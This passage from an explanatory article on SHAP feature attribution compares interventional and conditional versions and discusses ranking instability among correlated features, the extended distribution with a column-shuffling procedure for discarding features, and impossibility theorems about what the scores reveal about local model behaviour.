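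They also discuss a remedy by Frye and colleagues that averages only over orders in which causes join before their effects. In the copied-feature example, if x₁ causes x₂, then x₁ joins first and gets the full 0.5. But if x₂ causes x₁, then x₂ gets the full 0.5 and x₁ gets nothing, which is the opposite of what a sensitivity test would show, because the model uses only x₁.

### Which question each version answers

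Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is correct in general. They call interventional SHAP "true to the model" and conditional SHAP "true to the data". Interventional SHAP describes how the output depends on the values entered, while conditional SHAP describes how much learning a feature's value changes the expected output. In the copied-feature example, learning that x₂ = 1 is enough to predict an output of 1, but entering a different value for x₂ doesn't change the output.

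They support each choice with an experiment. The LendingClub test described earlier favours interventional SHAP, but that result was almost guaranteed. The model is linear in log odds, so its interventional scores equal the replacement effects the test measures.

The second experiment uses gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated each patient's drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, which tends to leave only a few features from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one at every position in the list. The Lasso had presumably dropped some causal genes in favour of correlated ones, and conditional SHAP gave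 the dropped genes some credit.

A researcher choosing genes for laboratory tests would have good reason to prefer the conditional ranking. But that ranking would be a poor guide to how the Lasso responds when a gene's value changes, because a gene with a coefficient of zero has no effect on the output. Chen and colleagues also got better interventional rankings by replacing the Lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients more evenly over correlated features. The elastic net took seconds to train, while the preliminary calculations for conditional SHAP took six hours.

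### What tree software computes by default

Analysts often compute SHAP for tree-based models without choosing a version, so the default matters. According to *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022), the tree explainer in the shap package defaults to the interventional version when the user supplies reference data. An older edition of the SHAP documentation lists the tree-path setting as the default when the user supplies none.

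In the current SHAP documentation, this option defaults to "auto", and the explainer doesn't require reference data. The name suggests that the software still chooses a setting based on whether the user has supplied any. The tree explainer in another package, shapiq, defaults to a path-dependent mode. An analyst who wants interventional scores should therefore select that setting explicitly and supply the reference data.

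The tree-path setting only roughly approximates conditional SHAP. When a tree splits on an absent feature, the software follows both branches and weights them by the number of training rows that went down each. Kumar and colleagues point out that the trees contain no information about features outside the model, so this method cannot credit those features.

A tree for the copied-feature example needs only one split, on x₁. If x₂ is the only feature kept, the software averages the two branches and gets 0.5, whereas exact conditional SHAP gets 1. The software therefore scores x₁ at 0.5 and x₂ at 0, the same as interventional SHAP. A feature that no tree splits on scores zero under both settings, but the settings can give different scores to correlated features that the trees use.

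### When retraining reverses the order

Correlated features can also cause a ranking to reverse when a model is retrained, even with interventional scores. Suppose a second training run produces f = x₂ instead of f = x₁. The two models make the same prediction for every row in the data because the features are copies. At (1,1), the second model's interventional scores are 0 and 0.5, the reverse of the first model's. The replacement effects are reversed too, so each ranking correctly describes its own model. The freight classifiers disagreed partly because they were different types of model, but this reversal can occur between models of the same type.

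*The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint of May 2026 by Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads, measures how often this happens. They trained 50 models with XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting program, on a dataset of 569 breast tumours. The 30 features describe cell nuclei, and "worst" refers to the largest values in a sample. For each model they ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP score, and then counted how often the order of two features reversed between models:

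| Pair of features | Correlation | Order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Mean area and mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

Both pairs with a correlation of 0.99 reverse less often than the first pair, so correlation alone doesn't determine the rate. To reverse often, two features also need similar scores. Averaged over the 50 models, worst perimeter scored 0.940 and worst area 0.901, so a small change in training could put either one ahead.

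The preprint defines the 48 per cent rate inconsistently, sometimes as the share of model pairs that disagree and sometimes as the share of models with the less common order. On the first definition, 48 per cent means roughly a 60–40 split between the two orders, less even than the coin flip to which the preprint compares it. In another of its tables, the rate for the same pair of features is 44.8 per cent.

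Each model also had its own split of the data into training and test sets, as well as its own random seed, so the scores came from different tumours. Caraker and his co-authors repeated the experiment with the same training and test data for every model. Of the 435 feature pairs, the number that reversed more than 10 per cent of the time fell from 162 to 102. When they also turned off the random sampling of rows and features during training, all 50 models gave identical rankings. The choice of data therefore caused some reversals, but most of the unstable pairs remained when only the seed varied.

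### What the impossibility result assumes

The preprint's main theorem is that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher score. A stable ranking is the same for every model. A complete ranking orders every pair of features without ties. This is different from completeness in the sense of scores adding up.

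The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. The proof is short because a single ranking must put one of the two first, which contradicts one of the models. The assumption already contains almost all of the conclusion, so the important question is when the assumption holds.

Caraker and his co-authors argue that it holds if the two features are interchangeable in the data and training is random, with no built-in bias toward either. Each order should then appear half the time. They checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, but Lean cannot check whether the features in a real dataset are interchangeable.

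Correlated features often keep a stable order in SHAP rankings. The preprint reports three correlated pairs in a dataset of LendingClub loans, one with a correlation of 0.86, and none was unstable. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 52 had at least one correlated pair whose order reversed more than 10 per cent of the time. Because one such pair was enough for a dataset to count, the survey doesn't imply that two-thirds of SHAP rankings are unreliable as a whole.

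It is less clear how different the features must be. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the reversals stopped once the features' true coefficients were 1.1 and 0.9. In another with the same correlation and the same gap between coefficients, the order still reversed 48 per cent of the time.

Switching to conditional SHAP doesn't reliably help. If the features are exact copies, they tie under either model, so their order can't reverse, but the ranking is no longer complete. If they are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.98, the model f = x₁ has mean absolute conditional scores of about 0.42 for x₁ and 0.39 for x₂, and f = x₂ reverses them. The gap is much smaller than with interventional SHAP, where the scores are 0.80 and 0. The preprint reaches the same conclusion for features with equal effects and symmetric causal roles. Its experiments don't test this directly because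 they used the shap package's interventional setting, which the preprint states does not exactly implement conditional SHAP.

The preprint recommends averaging the mean absolute scores of at least 25 models and reporting a tie when the difference is indistinguishable from noise. With averages over 25 models, the order of worst perimeter and worst area still reversed 30 per cent of the time. The rate fell to zero for averages over 50 models, but the experiment had only 50, so every such average probably used the same ones. An averaged ranking also describes a set of models rather than a single one. If a hospital uses only the model f = x₁, an average that ties x₁ with x₂ is a worse guide to that model's sensitivity than the model's own interventional ranking.

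### Gene rankings from a small sample

An average over many models is more useful when the aim is to learn about the data. In *RoSHAP*, another preprint from May 2026, Xiang, Shi and colleagues trained XGBoost to distinguish two types of leukaemia, using a classic dataset of 72 samples, each with 7,129 measurements of gene activity. They trained three models, each on a different split into training and test data. All three classified their test samples perfectly, but the top three genes by SHAP score differed each time.

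This example shows that accurate predictions don't guarantee a repeatable ranking, which matters to a laboratory that can afford to test only a few genes. It doesn't establish that correlation caused the rankings to vary, though. With about a hundred times as many measurements as samples, several small sets of genes may separate the two types equally well, some of them by chance. The test sets were also only part of the 72 samples, so a perfect score is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem.

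Xiang and colleagues propose to retrain the model on many random resamples of the data and to rank the features by

RoSHAPⱼ = (1 − P₀ⱼ) · mⱼ² / sⱼ

Feature j's total for a run is the sum of its absolute SHAP scores over the samples left out of training. P₀ⱼ is the share of runs in which this total is zero, mⱼ is the median of the nonzero totals, and sⱼ is the standard deviation of the totals across runs. A feature ranks high if its totals are large, vary little and are rarely zero.

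The test of the new measure used simulated data with 600 rows and 1,000 features, only ten of which were related to the outcome. An ordinary SHAP ranking from a single model gave the most informative feature a score of 0.00 and placed it 669th. The new measure, based on 1,000 retrained models, placed it first. The score of 0.00 may still have been accurate for the single model, because its trees may have relied on the other informative features instead. If so, changing the most informative feature would have had little or no effect on that model's predictions.

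## A needed feature that scores zero on all the data

A feature's mean SHAP score may be zero because the model ignores the feature, but it can also be zero when the model uses it. A zero at a single input is weak evidence that the model ignores the feature, because positive and negative terms can cancel there, as in the four-value function. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that even a zero at every data point, which seems like much stronger evidence, does not prove that the model ignores the feature.

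In their example, the data lie on a two-dimensional ring and the output varies with both features. Feature 1 (x₁) has an interventional SHAP score of exactly zero at every point of the ring, so it ranks last. Yet some points on the ring have the same x₂ but differ in x₁ and in output, so x₂ alone does not determine the output.

They define a feature as unneeded on a set of inputs if any two inputs in the set that agree on all the other features have the same output. Feature 1 does not meet this definition on the ring.

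### How outputs off the ring cancel the dependence

To compute the scores, SHAP has to run the model at points off the ring. It keeps x₁ from the point being explained and takes x₂ from another row, and the combined point often falls in the hole of the ring or in a corner outside it. These are off-data queries, meaning inputs that SHAP uses but the data never contain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the model's outputs there to exactly cancel the effect of x₁ on the ring.

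A smaller case can be checked by hand. Suppose the data contain only the four points (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), all equally common, and the model is

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · (1 − 4x₂²)

Each feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1, which gives nine combinations. Four of them occur in the data:

| | x₂ = −1 | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | −3 | 1 (data) | −3 |
| x₁ = 0 | 0 (data) | 0 | 0 (data) |
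| x₁ = −1 | 3 | −1 (data) | 3 |

The output equals x₁ at all four data points, so an analyst who only cares about the data could discard x₂. They could not discard x₁, because (1,0) and (−1,0) have the same x₂ but different outputs.

Now take the input (1,0). With no features kept, the average output is 0. With only x₁ kept, x₂ is 0 half of the time, which gives an output of 1, and −1 or 1 the other half, which gives −3. The average is −1. With only x₂ kept, the outputs 1, −1, 0 and 0 average to 0. The scores are

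φ₁ = ½ · (−1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0) = 0

φ₂ = ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (1 − (−1)) = 1

x₁ raises the output by 1 when it joins last, which is its true effect on the data, but lowers the average output by 1 when it joins first. The drop comes from the outputs of −3 at (1,1) and (1,−1), two points that never occur in the data. The two effects cancel, so x₁ scores 0. The same cancellation happens at (−1,0), and both features score 0 at the other two data points. Over the whole dataset, the mean absolute score is 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂.

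Local sensitivity ranks the features in the opposite order. At every data point, the derivative with respect to x₂ is zero, while the derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 or −3. Conditional SHAP, which evaluates the model only on inputs that occur in the data, would give x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0 at (1,0), though it has the fault described in the previous section.

The model f = x₁ has the same outputs at all four data points, but its SHAP values give x₁ all the credit and x₂ none. No test set from the same source, however large, can distinguish the two models, even though their SHAP rankings are reversed.

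*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows how much SHAP scores can depend on a model's outputs away from the data. It considers data on the diagonal of a square and functions that have an average output of zero and are constant on each cell of a grid. For any two such functions that agree at the input being explained, changing the first only in cells off the diagonal can give it the second's SHAP scores at that input while leaving its predictions on the data unchanged. An analyst therefore cannot learn anything about the model's predictions elsewhere on the diagonal from the scores at one input.

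These are all constructed functions, and a trained model would produce exact zeros at every data point only by a remarkable coincidence. Partial cancellation is more plausible because training does little to directly constrain outputs far from the data, but these examples don't show how often it happens. People can also deliberately exploit off-data behaviour to make an unfair model look fair.

### The extended distribution

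To fix this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also compute the scores at off-data points. They define the extended distribution, in which each feature keeps its own distribution but is drawn independently of the others. The extended support is the set of points this distribution can produce. For the ring, it is a square that includes the hole and the corners, and in the small example it is all nine cells of the table.

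Interventional SHAP ignores the correlation between the features it keeps and those it replaces. But it takes all the replacement values from one row, so the replaced features stay correlated with each other. The extended distribution removes that correlation too. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls SHAP with such replacements "joint-marginal" and warns that it worsens the problem of impossible inputs, although the analysts in its study rated this version the clearest.

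In the small example, x₁ has a score of −2x₁x₂², which is zero at the four data points and at (0,0), but 2 or −2 in the four corners. Averaged over the extended distribution, the absolute score of x₁ is 0.5, the same as that of x₂, so the dependence on x₁ is now visible.

### Why zeros everywhere are enough

According to Theorem 6, the first main result, an analyst can discard a feature on the extended support if and only if its interventional SHAP score is zero at every point there. The analyst has to expand the set of explained points but can keep the same reference data.

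On the extended support, any value of one feature can occur with any values of the others, so a feature can be discarded exactly when changing it alone, within its observed values, never changes the output. The theorem therefore links SHAP directly to sensitivity. It also covers the real data, because every real data point belongs to the extended support.

If changing feature i alone never changes the model's output, the feature's SHAP value is zero, because each bracket in the Shapley formula compares outputs at points that differ only in feature i.

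The other direction has a short proof when there are two features. If the score of x₁ is zero everywhere, the Shapley formula can be rearranged to

f(x₁, x₂) = a(x₂) − h(x₁)

Here h(x₁) is the average output with only x₁ kept, and a(x₂) is the average output with only x₂ kept plus the overall average. Now keep x₁ fixed and average both sides over x₂. The left side becomes h(x₁), by definition, so

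h(x₁) = E[ a(X₂) ] − h(x₁)

and h(x₁) = ½ · E[ a(X₂) ], which is the same number for every x₁. The output therefore depends only on x₂.

The averaging step requires the first equation to hold at every combination of x₁ with a possible x₂. If the score is zero only on the data, the equation holds only there, and the step fails. In the small example, the equation holds at (1,0) but not at (1,1) or (1,−1), whose outputs cancel.

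With more features, the proof writes the score as the difference between two weighted averages of v(S), one over the sets that contain feature i and one over the sets that do not. The second average does not depend on xᵢ. If the score is zero everywhere, the two averages are equal, so the first cannot depend on xᵢ either.

We still need to show that f itself ignores xᵢ. The first part contains f, which comes from the set of all features and has a weight of 1/d, plus averaged versions of f. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the averaged versions cannot cancel f's dependence on xᵢ, because two different functions never produce the same first part. Functions that ignore xᵢ produce first parts that ignore xᵢ, and on a finite grid a counting argument shows that no other functions do.

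When features are correlated, averaging over one group of features and then another can give a different result from averaging in the reverse order. To handle this, they use the theory of Lie algebras, which studies operations whose order matters.

They also checked the result numerically. They had found the ring function with a linear program, an optimization method that works here because SHAP scores are linear in the model's outputs. When they required feature 1's score to be zero on the whole extended support, the program no longer produced a function that depends on that feature.

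### When the scores are small but not zero

Real scores are rarely exactly zero, so Theorem 11 deals with small ones. It assumes that the model's output lies between 0 and 1, and it uses the extended distribution both for the explained points and for the reference data. If feature i's mean absolute score is at most ε, there is a function g that ignores feature i and satisfies

E[ (f(X) − g(X))² ] ≤ d² · ε

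where X comes from the extended distribution and d is the number of features.

The factor d² arises because SHAP divides each interaction equally among its features, so a feature gets at least 1/d of every effect it takes part in. When the features are independent, these effects are orthogonal (the average product of any two is zero), as *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) notes. Different effects therefore cannot cancel in a mean square, so removing all of a feature's effects changes the mean square by at most d² times the mean square of its scores.

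For g one can take the model's output averaged over replacement values of feature i. Then f − g is the average replacement effect R̄ᵢ from the first section, and the theorem becomes

E[ R̄ᵢ² ] ≤ d² · E[ φᵢ² ] ≤ d² · E|φᵢ| ≤ d² · ε

The second step holds because the scores lie between −1 and 1, so their squares are no larger than their absolute values. Averaging cannot hide the positive and negative effects of single replacements here, because when a feature takes a random value from the reference data, the mean squared change in the output is exactly twice E[ R̄ᵢ² ].

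The bound is loose in practice. When outputs lie between 0 and 1, a constant guess of ½ is never off by more than ½, so its mean squared error is at most 0.25. The theorem is useful only if d²ε is below 0.25. This requires a mean absolute score below 0.0025 with ten features, and below about 0.00011 with the freight classifier's 47.

Averaging squared scores gives a much tighter bound. Suppose one of ten features scores 0.01 or −0.01 everywhere. The mean absolute score is 0.01, and the theorem gives a bound of 100 × 0.01 = 1, which is useless. The mean squared score is 0.0001, and the middle expression above gives 0.01, or a typical error of at most 0.1. An analyst who wants to drop features could report the mean squares beside the usual ranking, using the scores already computed.

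### The column-shuffling procedure

Nobody has to model the extended distribution to use it. Shuffling the columns of the dataset independently gives rows that behave much like draws from it:

1. Put the data in a table with one row per example and one column per feature.
2. Shuffle each column separately, with a new random order for each.
3. Run KernelSHAP on the shuffled table, using its rows both as the inputs to explain and as the reference data.
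4. Average the absolute scores for each feature over the rows.

Shuffling the columns leaves each feature's distribution unchanged and removes only the links between columns. It requires no retraining and no change to the SHAP software. Unlike permutation importance, it shuffles all the columns at once and does not need the true outcomes.

KernelSHAP estimates the scores with a linear regression. It represents each set of features as a row of zeros and ones, fits the values v(S) to these rows, and reports the coefficients as scores. Theorem 12 gives almost the same guarantee for these estimates as Theorem 11 gives for exact scores. If feature i's mean absolute KernelSHAP score on the shuffled table is at most ε, some function that ignores feature i has a mean squared error of at most

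d² · (ε + η)

The extra term η is the gap between the mean absolute scores KernelSHAP computes from the sample and the values they approach as the sample grows.

A linear regression's coefficients are weighted sums of the values it fits, so in the limit each KernelSHAP score is a weighted sum of the values v(S). The proof uses only two facts about the weights. Sets that contain feature i have weights of zero or more, and the set of all features has a weight of 1/d. The remaining weights can have any sign. Because the proof doesn't compare KernelSHAP's estimates with true SHAP scores, any other method whose scores are weighted sums with these properties would have the same guarantee, even if its scores approximated SHAP poorly.

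This independence from accuracy is a limited advantage. Bhattacharjee and colleagues remark that KernelSHAP lacks a formal connection to interventional SHAP, but *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022) derives one, following Lundberg and Lee. The regression returns the exact Shapley values when it includes every set of features, so KernelSHAP's limit is the true score. η then measures how far the sample's mean absolute scores are from the true ones. Individual scores may be inaccurate, but their mean absolute values must be close to the true means. The bound multiplies any remaining error by d², so with ten features, an η of 0.001 adds 0.1 to the bound.

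How quickly η shrinks depends on the model and the sampling. *Shapley Values* (2025) confirms that the estimates converge to the true scores as KernelSHAP samples more sets. The version in Theorem 12 draws the sets at random, but the shap package starts with the sets that contain one feature or all but one, then moves to those that contain two or all but two, and so on. Herren and colleagues find that the first 2d sets are enough to divide the effects correctly if no interaction involves more than two features. With 47 features, this means 94 sets out of more than 140 trillion.

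### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorems concern features with low scores, so they don't show that a feature with a high score matters on the real data. In the small example, x₂ scores 0.5 on the extended distribution, the same as x₁, even though the real outputs depend only on x₁. The score of x₂ comes from the model's behaviour at combinations of feature values that never occur.

A redundant feature can also score highly. In the copied-feature example, an analyst can discard x₁ on the real data because x₂ contains the same information. Shuffling separates the copies, and x₁ then scores highly. That score is right for measuring what happens when someone changes x₁ alone, but it means the procedure may keep features that a smaller model wouldn't need.

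The theorems don't support the order of the features either. Shuffling removes correlations but not interactions, and interactions can still make the SHAP scores rank the features differently from the replacement effects, as in the earlier example of features A and B.

Even when a score is low, Theorem 11 only limits the average error on shuffled rows, which may look very different from real ones. Suppose there are ten features, each 0 or 1 equally often. In the real data, x₂ to x₁₀ are always equal to each other, and x₁ is independent of them. The model outputs 1 if all ten features are 1, and 0 otherwise. In half of the real rows, x₂ to x₁₀ are all 1, so x₁ alone decides the output.

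After shuffling, the other nine features are all 1 in only about one row in 512, so x₁ almost never matters. Its mean absolute score is 1/1024 (about 0.001), and the theorem's bound is 100/1024 (about 0.098). But on the real data, any function that ignores x₁ has a mean squared error of at least 0.125. The ordinary procedure, which scores the real rows and also uses them as reference data, does better here, giving x₁ a mean absolute score of 0.15.

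So an analyst can justify discarding a feature on the real data if its score is exactly zero on the whole extended support. If the score is only small, discarding the feature is justified only if real rows are not too rare among the shuffled ones, and strong correlation among many features can make real rows very rare. The analyst can check by replacing the feature in real rows with its average or with random values and measuring how much the predictions change.

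Dropping several features at once is safer on the extended support than on the real data. If two features are exact copies, you may be able to drop either one on the real data while keeping the other, but dropping both loses the information. On the extended support, if the output doesn't depend on either of two features separately, it doesn't depend on them together. For small scores the bounds add up, so dropping five features that each have a bound of 0.01 gives a mean squared error of at most 0.05.

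Theorem 11 also guarantees only that a suitable function g exists. Analysts usually drop a feature and train a new model, which may use the remaining features differently from g. Because the guarantee is about the original model's outputs, it cannot establish that a feature is irrelevant to the real-world outcome.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not recommend SHAP as the first choice for removing features, and say better methods exist. They wanted to find out when the common practice of using it this way is sound. Their survey of ten recent scientific papers suggests that researchers care more about the top of the ranking. One team chose the top four of 32 features in a wastewater treatment plant for closer study, and another picked the top 20 of 48 biological measurements that predict a person's physiological age. The new guarantee does little to justify either choice, because it applies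 to the features these teams left out, and only if the scores come from shuffled data.

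## Small neural networks on eight datasets

A SHAP score of zero across the whole extended support proves that changing the feature never changes the output. A nonzero score proves much less about what happens near a particular input, even when the model has only one feature. Suppose x takes every value between −1 and 1 with equal probability, and

f(x) = 0 if x < −0.2, and 1 otherwise

The output is 1 on 60 per cent of the range, so the average output is 0.6. At x = 0.1, the only feature gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average:

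φ = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4

But the function is flat around this input, so x could fall by 0.3 or rise to 1 and the output would still be 1. The score correctly measures the average effect of replacing x, because a random reference value is below −0.2 in 40 per cent of cases and then lowers the output by 1. That effect comes entirely from the step at −0.2, so the score doesn't help someone who wants to know about changes too small to reach it.

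Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a family of methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing on questions about small changes. They also test how well SHAP answers such questions for trained neural networks.

### The theorem's premises

The first premise is that the method is complete and linear. Completeness has the same meaning as before: the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Linearity concerns additive models, f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). A method is linear if feature i always gets the same score in such a model as it would if fᵢ were the whole model. A model with one feature has only one score, which completeness fixes, so the two properties together determine every score in an additive model:

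φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[ fᵢ(Xᵢ) ]

This is the formula derived earlier for interventional SHAP. Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a reference point to the input, is also complete and linear.

Elsewhere, "linearity" often means that adding two models together adds their scores. Conditional SHAP has that property but does not always have the linearity property used here. For f = x₁ + x₂ with a correlation of 0.8, it gave scores of 2.8 and −0.8 at the input (2,0), whereas the features would score 2 and 0 if each were scored alone. The theorem therefore covers conditional SHAP only when the features are independent, in which case the two versions of SHAP give the same scores.

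The second premise is that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions, whose graphs consist of straight segments. Neural networks meet this condition, but linear models do not. For a linear model, dividing the score βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) by xᵢ − μᵢ gives the slope βᵢ.

The third premise is that some reference data lie outside the neighbourhood the analyst is asking about. If all the data lay inside it, the score would depend only on the model's behaviour there. For instance, if the only reference value were 0.05 below the input and the function were linear between the two, the score would be 0.05 times the slope, and the analyst could divide by 0.05 to get the slope.

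### Fitting any score to any slope

The proof constructs models that behave in any chosen way near the input and still have any chosen score. To see how, keep the input at x = 0.1 and let the neighbourhood run from 0 to 0.2. Inside it, let the function be a straight line with slope s that passes through 1 at the input. Everywhere else, let the output be a constant c:

f(x) = 1 + s(x − 0.1) for x from 0 to 0.2, and c otherwise

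The neighbourhood contains a tenth of the reference data, and the average output there is 1 whatever the slope. The overall average is therefore 0.1 + 0.9c, and the score is

φ = 1 − (0.1 + 0.9c) = 0.9(1 − c)

The slope has dropped out, so the score depends only on the output outside the neighbourhood:

| Slope near the input | Output elsewhere | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.4 |
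| −5 | 0.56 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.56 | −0.5 |

The first three models have the same prediction, average and score, but a small increase in x raises the output of the first, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. The first and last models behave identically near the input, but their scores have opposite signs. These functions jump at the edges of the neighbourhood. Replacing each jump with a steep line and adjusting c slightly makes them continuous, so a neural network can compute them.

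The same construction works for several features. The model is the sum of the one-feature functions, so by linearity, changing one function does not affect the other features' scores. An analyst who sees all the scores cannot tell which features raise the output, which lower it and which have no effect nearby.

These models are additive, so interactions don't contribute to the failure. Their SHAP scores exactly equal the average replacement effects, as in every additive model, but contain no information about the slope. This problem differs from the one with redundant features, where the score misstated the replacement effect itself.

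Limits on the model's output restrict the scores this construction can produce, but don't always prevent it from working. If the output is a probability and the prediction is 0.5, the construction can produce any score from −0.45 to 0.45, whether the line rises, falls or stays flat. If the neighbourhood contained nine-tenths of the reference data, however, a prediction of 1 with a score of 0.4 would need an output of −3 elsewhere, but a probability can't be negative.

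### What "no better than random guessing" means

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the analyst's question as a statistical test. The analyst applies a rule to the scores to decide whether a claim about the model is true, such as "a small increase in this feature raises the output". The rule may be as simple as accepting the claim whenever the score is positive, and it may involve chance.

Two numbers describe how well the rule works. Its sensitivity is the probability of a yes when the claim is true, and its specificity is the probability of a no when the claim is false. (Sensitivity in this statistical sense is a property of the test, not of the model.) Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models in the class for which the claim is true or false. The theorem states that for any rule based on the scores of a complete and linear method,

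sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The proof requires only two models from the construction that have identical scores, where the claim is true for one and false for the other. Because the scores are identical, the rule returns yes with the same probability p for both models, so its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity is at most 1 − p.

No way of using the scores can guarantee a better result than ignoring them and answering yes with probability p, which reaches exactly that limit. For example, flipping a fair coin gives 0.5 and 0.5, and always answering yes gives 1 and 0.

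Some models in the class may have SHAP scores that point in the right direction for every input, but the theorem implies that a user cannot tell from the scores alone whether a given model is one of them. It doesn't imply that SHAP is right half of the time in practice.

Sarpong and Commey misread Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Interventional SHAP meets both of the theorem's requirements, and the result concerns what an analyst can infer from its scores. Their description is closer to *The Attribution Impossibility*, which shows that a ranking cannot meet three requirements at once when models disagree about correlated features. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not require correlated features or disagreement between trained models.

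*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method outside the premises. It scores the internal parts of a language model, and an appendix proves that it is neither complete nor linear. The method only compares scores with one another, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing and their sum is arbitrary. When it runs on a single part, there is nothing to compare and the score stays at its starting value of zero, so linearity would force every score to be zero. Being outside the premises means only that the proof based on them does not apply, which is also true of scores chosen at random.

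### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested SHAP on networks trained in the ordinary way. They trained ten small neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and used SHAP to explain 20 test examples. They then changed one feature at a time within 10 per cent of its range and ran the network on the changed inputs.

The experiments tested whether the scores could predict which way the output moved and whether it was sensitive to the feature. The direction matters for recourse, advice on how to obtain a different decision. Sensitivity matters for finding spurious features, which a model uses but should not.

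SHAP performed close to chance in almost all of these tests. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on the tabular data. Neither is complete, so the theorem does not cover them, and both mainly measure the model's behaviour near the input.

Such results can arise even in a linear model, without a specially constructed function. The score βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) has the same sign as the slope only if the feature's value is above its mean. When the values are spread symmetrically around the mean, the sign of the score therefore gives the wrong direction for half of the inputs.

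The size of the score is also a poor guide for comparing inputs, because it grows with the distance from the mean while the effect of a fixed move stays the same. If the analyst knows the model is linear, dividing the score by that distance corrects both errors. For other models, this correction can fail badly. In the step example, the mean is 0, so the division gives 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, but the true slope is 0.

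The number of examples limits the precision of the results. A method that gives the right direction 60 per cent of the time would get 10 or fewer out of 20 right in about a quarter of tests. The results for one network could easily fail to show a small advantage, although it should be easier to see across ten networks and eight datasets.

The experiments are also a few years old. The paper first appeared in December 2022, and Bilodeau and colleagues published the journal version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024. The SHAP formula has not changed since then, but results for small networks may not hold for much larger ones.

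### Whether real models are worst cases

In the experiments, SHAP did little better than chance on networks that nobody had designed to mislead. This counts against the objection that nobody would train a model like those in the proof, which behave one way near the input and in an unrelated way elsewhere. According to that objection, training usually produces smoother functions, so the SHAP score might be a good guide to local behaviour even though nothing guarantees it.

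This result does not extend to every kind of trained model, however. In tests published in June 2026, Spieker and colleagues also moved single features, and the SHAP ranking agreed with the size of the resulting changes much better than random scores did, though far from perfectly. Their candidates included neural networks, but only tree-based models were accurate enough to test. SHAP also does better when the changes to the features are larger, as in the freight study, which replaced several features at once across their full range.

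The two studies also tested the scores in different ways. Spieker and colleagues mainly compared the features of a single input with one another. In a linear model, a large coefficient increases both a feature's score and the effect of changing its value, so rankings by score and by effect will often have the same features at the top. A large coefficient doesn't help the score predict the direction of a change, because the score's sign also depends on whether the value is above or below the mean.

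Another of their tests gave results close to chance. It covered pairs of models with different top-ranked features for the same input, about 10 per cent of the pairs on the housing data and 12 per cent on the wine data. If the rankings reflect real differences, each model should respond more strongly to its own top feature than the other model does. At least one model did not in 76 per cent of these pairs on the housing data and 66 per cent on the wine data. If each model had an independent 50 per cent chance of passing, 75 per cent of pairs would fail.

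Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between the explanations of equally good models are often artifacts of the explanation method. A ranking for one of these tree-based models contains some information about its sensitivity, but a different top feature for a second model is weak evidence that the two models respond differently.

### How much depends on the class of models

Günther and colleagues give a theoretical account of when an explanation of one prediction reveals anything about a model's behaviour on other inputs. Suppose someone knows that a model belongs to a certain class, such as decision trees, and sees its prediction for one input. Many functions in the class would give that prediction, and an explanation rules out those that would have produced a different explanation.

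They call an explanation informative if the functions that remain have a lower Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how well a set of functions can fit random labels. This is a weak requirement, since any reduction counts.

For decision trees of unlimited depth, the SHAP scores at an input don't restrict the tree's outputs on any finite sample of points that share no feature value with that input. The scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep enough tree can put the sampled points into tiny leaves and give them any outputs, while keeping the average and the scores the same.

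The same is true of additive models in which each term is a deep tree on one feature. SHAP correctly gives each term's value at the input being explained, relative to that term's average. But a deep tree's output can change abruptly from one feature value to the next, so we can't infer the term's value at other inputs.

SHAP becomes informative if the trees have a maximum depth and the sample is large enough. A tree with a limited number of leaves cannot both fit every labelling of the sample and keep its average output at the value the scores require. Bilodeau and colleagues' second premise fails for a similar reason when the class contains only linear models. In both cases, how informative SHAP is depends largely on what the analyst already knows about the model.

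Gradients have a related weakness. They are not informative on the class of all differentiable functions, because a function's slope can change in a tiny region around the input while the function stays the same elsewhere. One example from Günther and colleagues is a linear function with tiny but steep ripples. The gradient at any given point measures the ripple, not the overall trend. Moving the feature by 10 per cent of its range would cross many ripples and follow the trend.

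Gradients become informative if both the function's steepness and the rate at which its slope changes are limited. Gradients therefore probably did better on some of the tabular datasets because those networks were smooth at the scale of the test. These results are not evidence that gradients work for neural networks in general.

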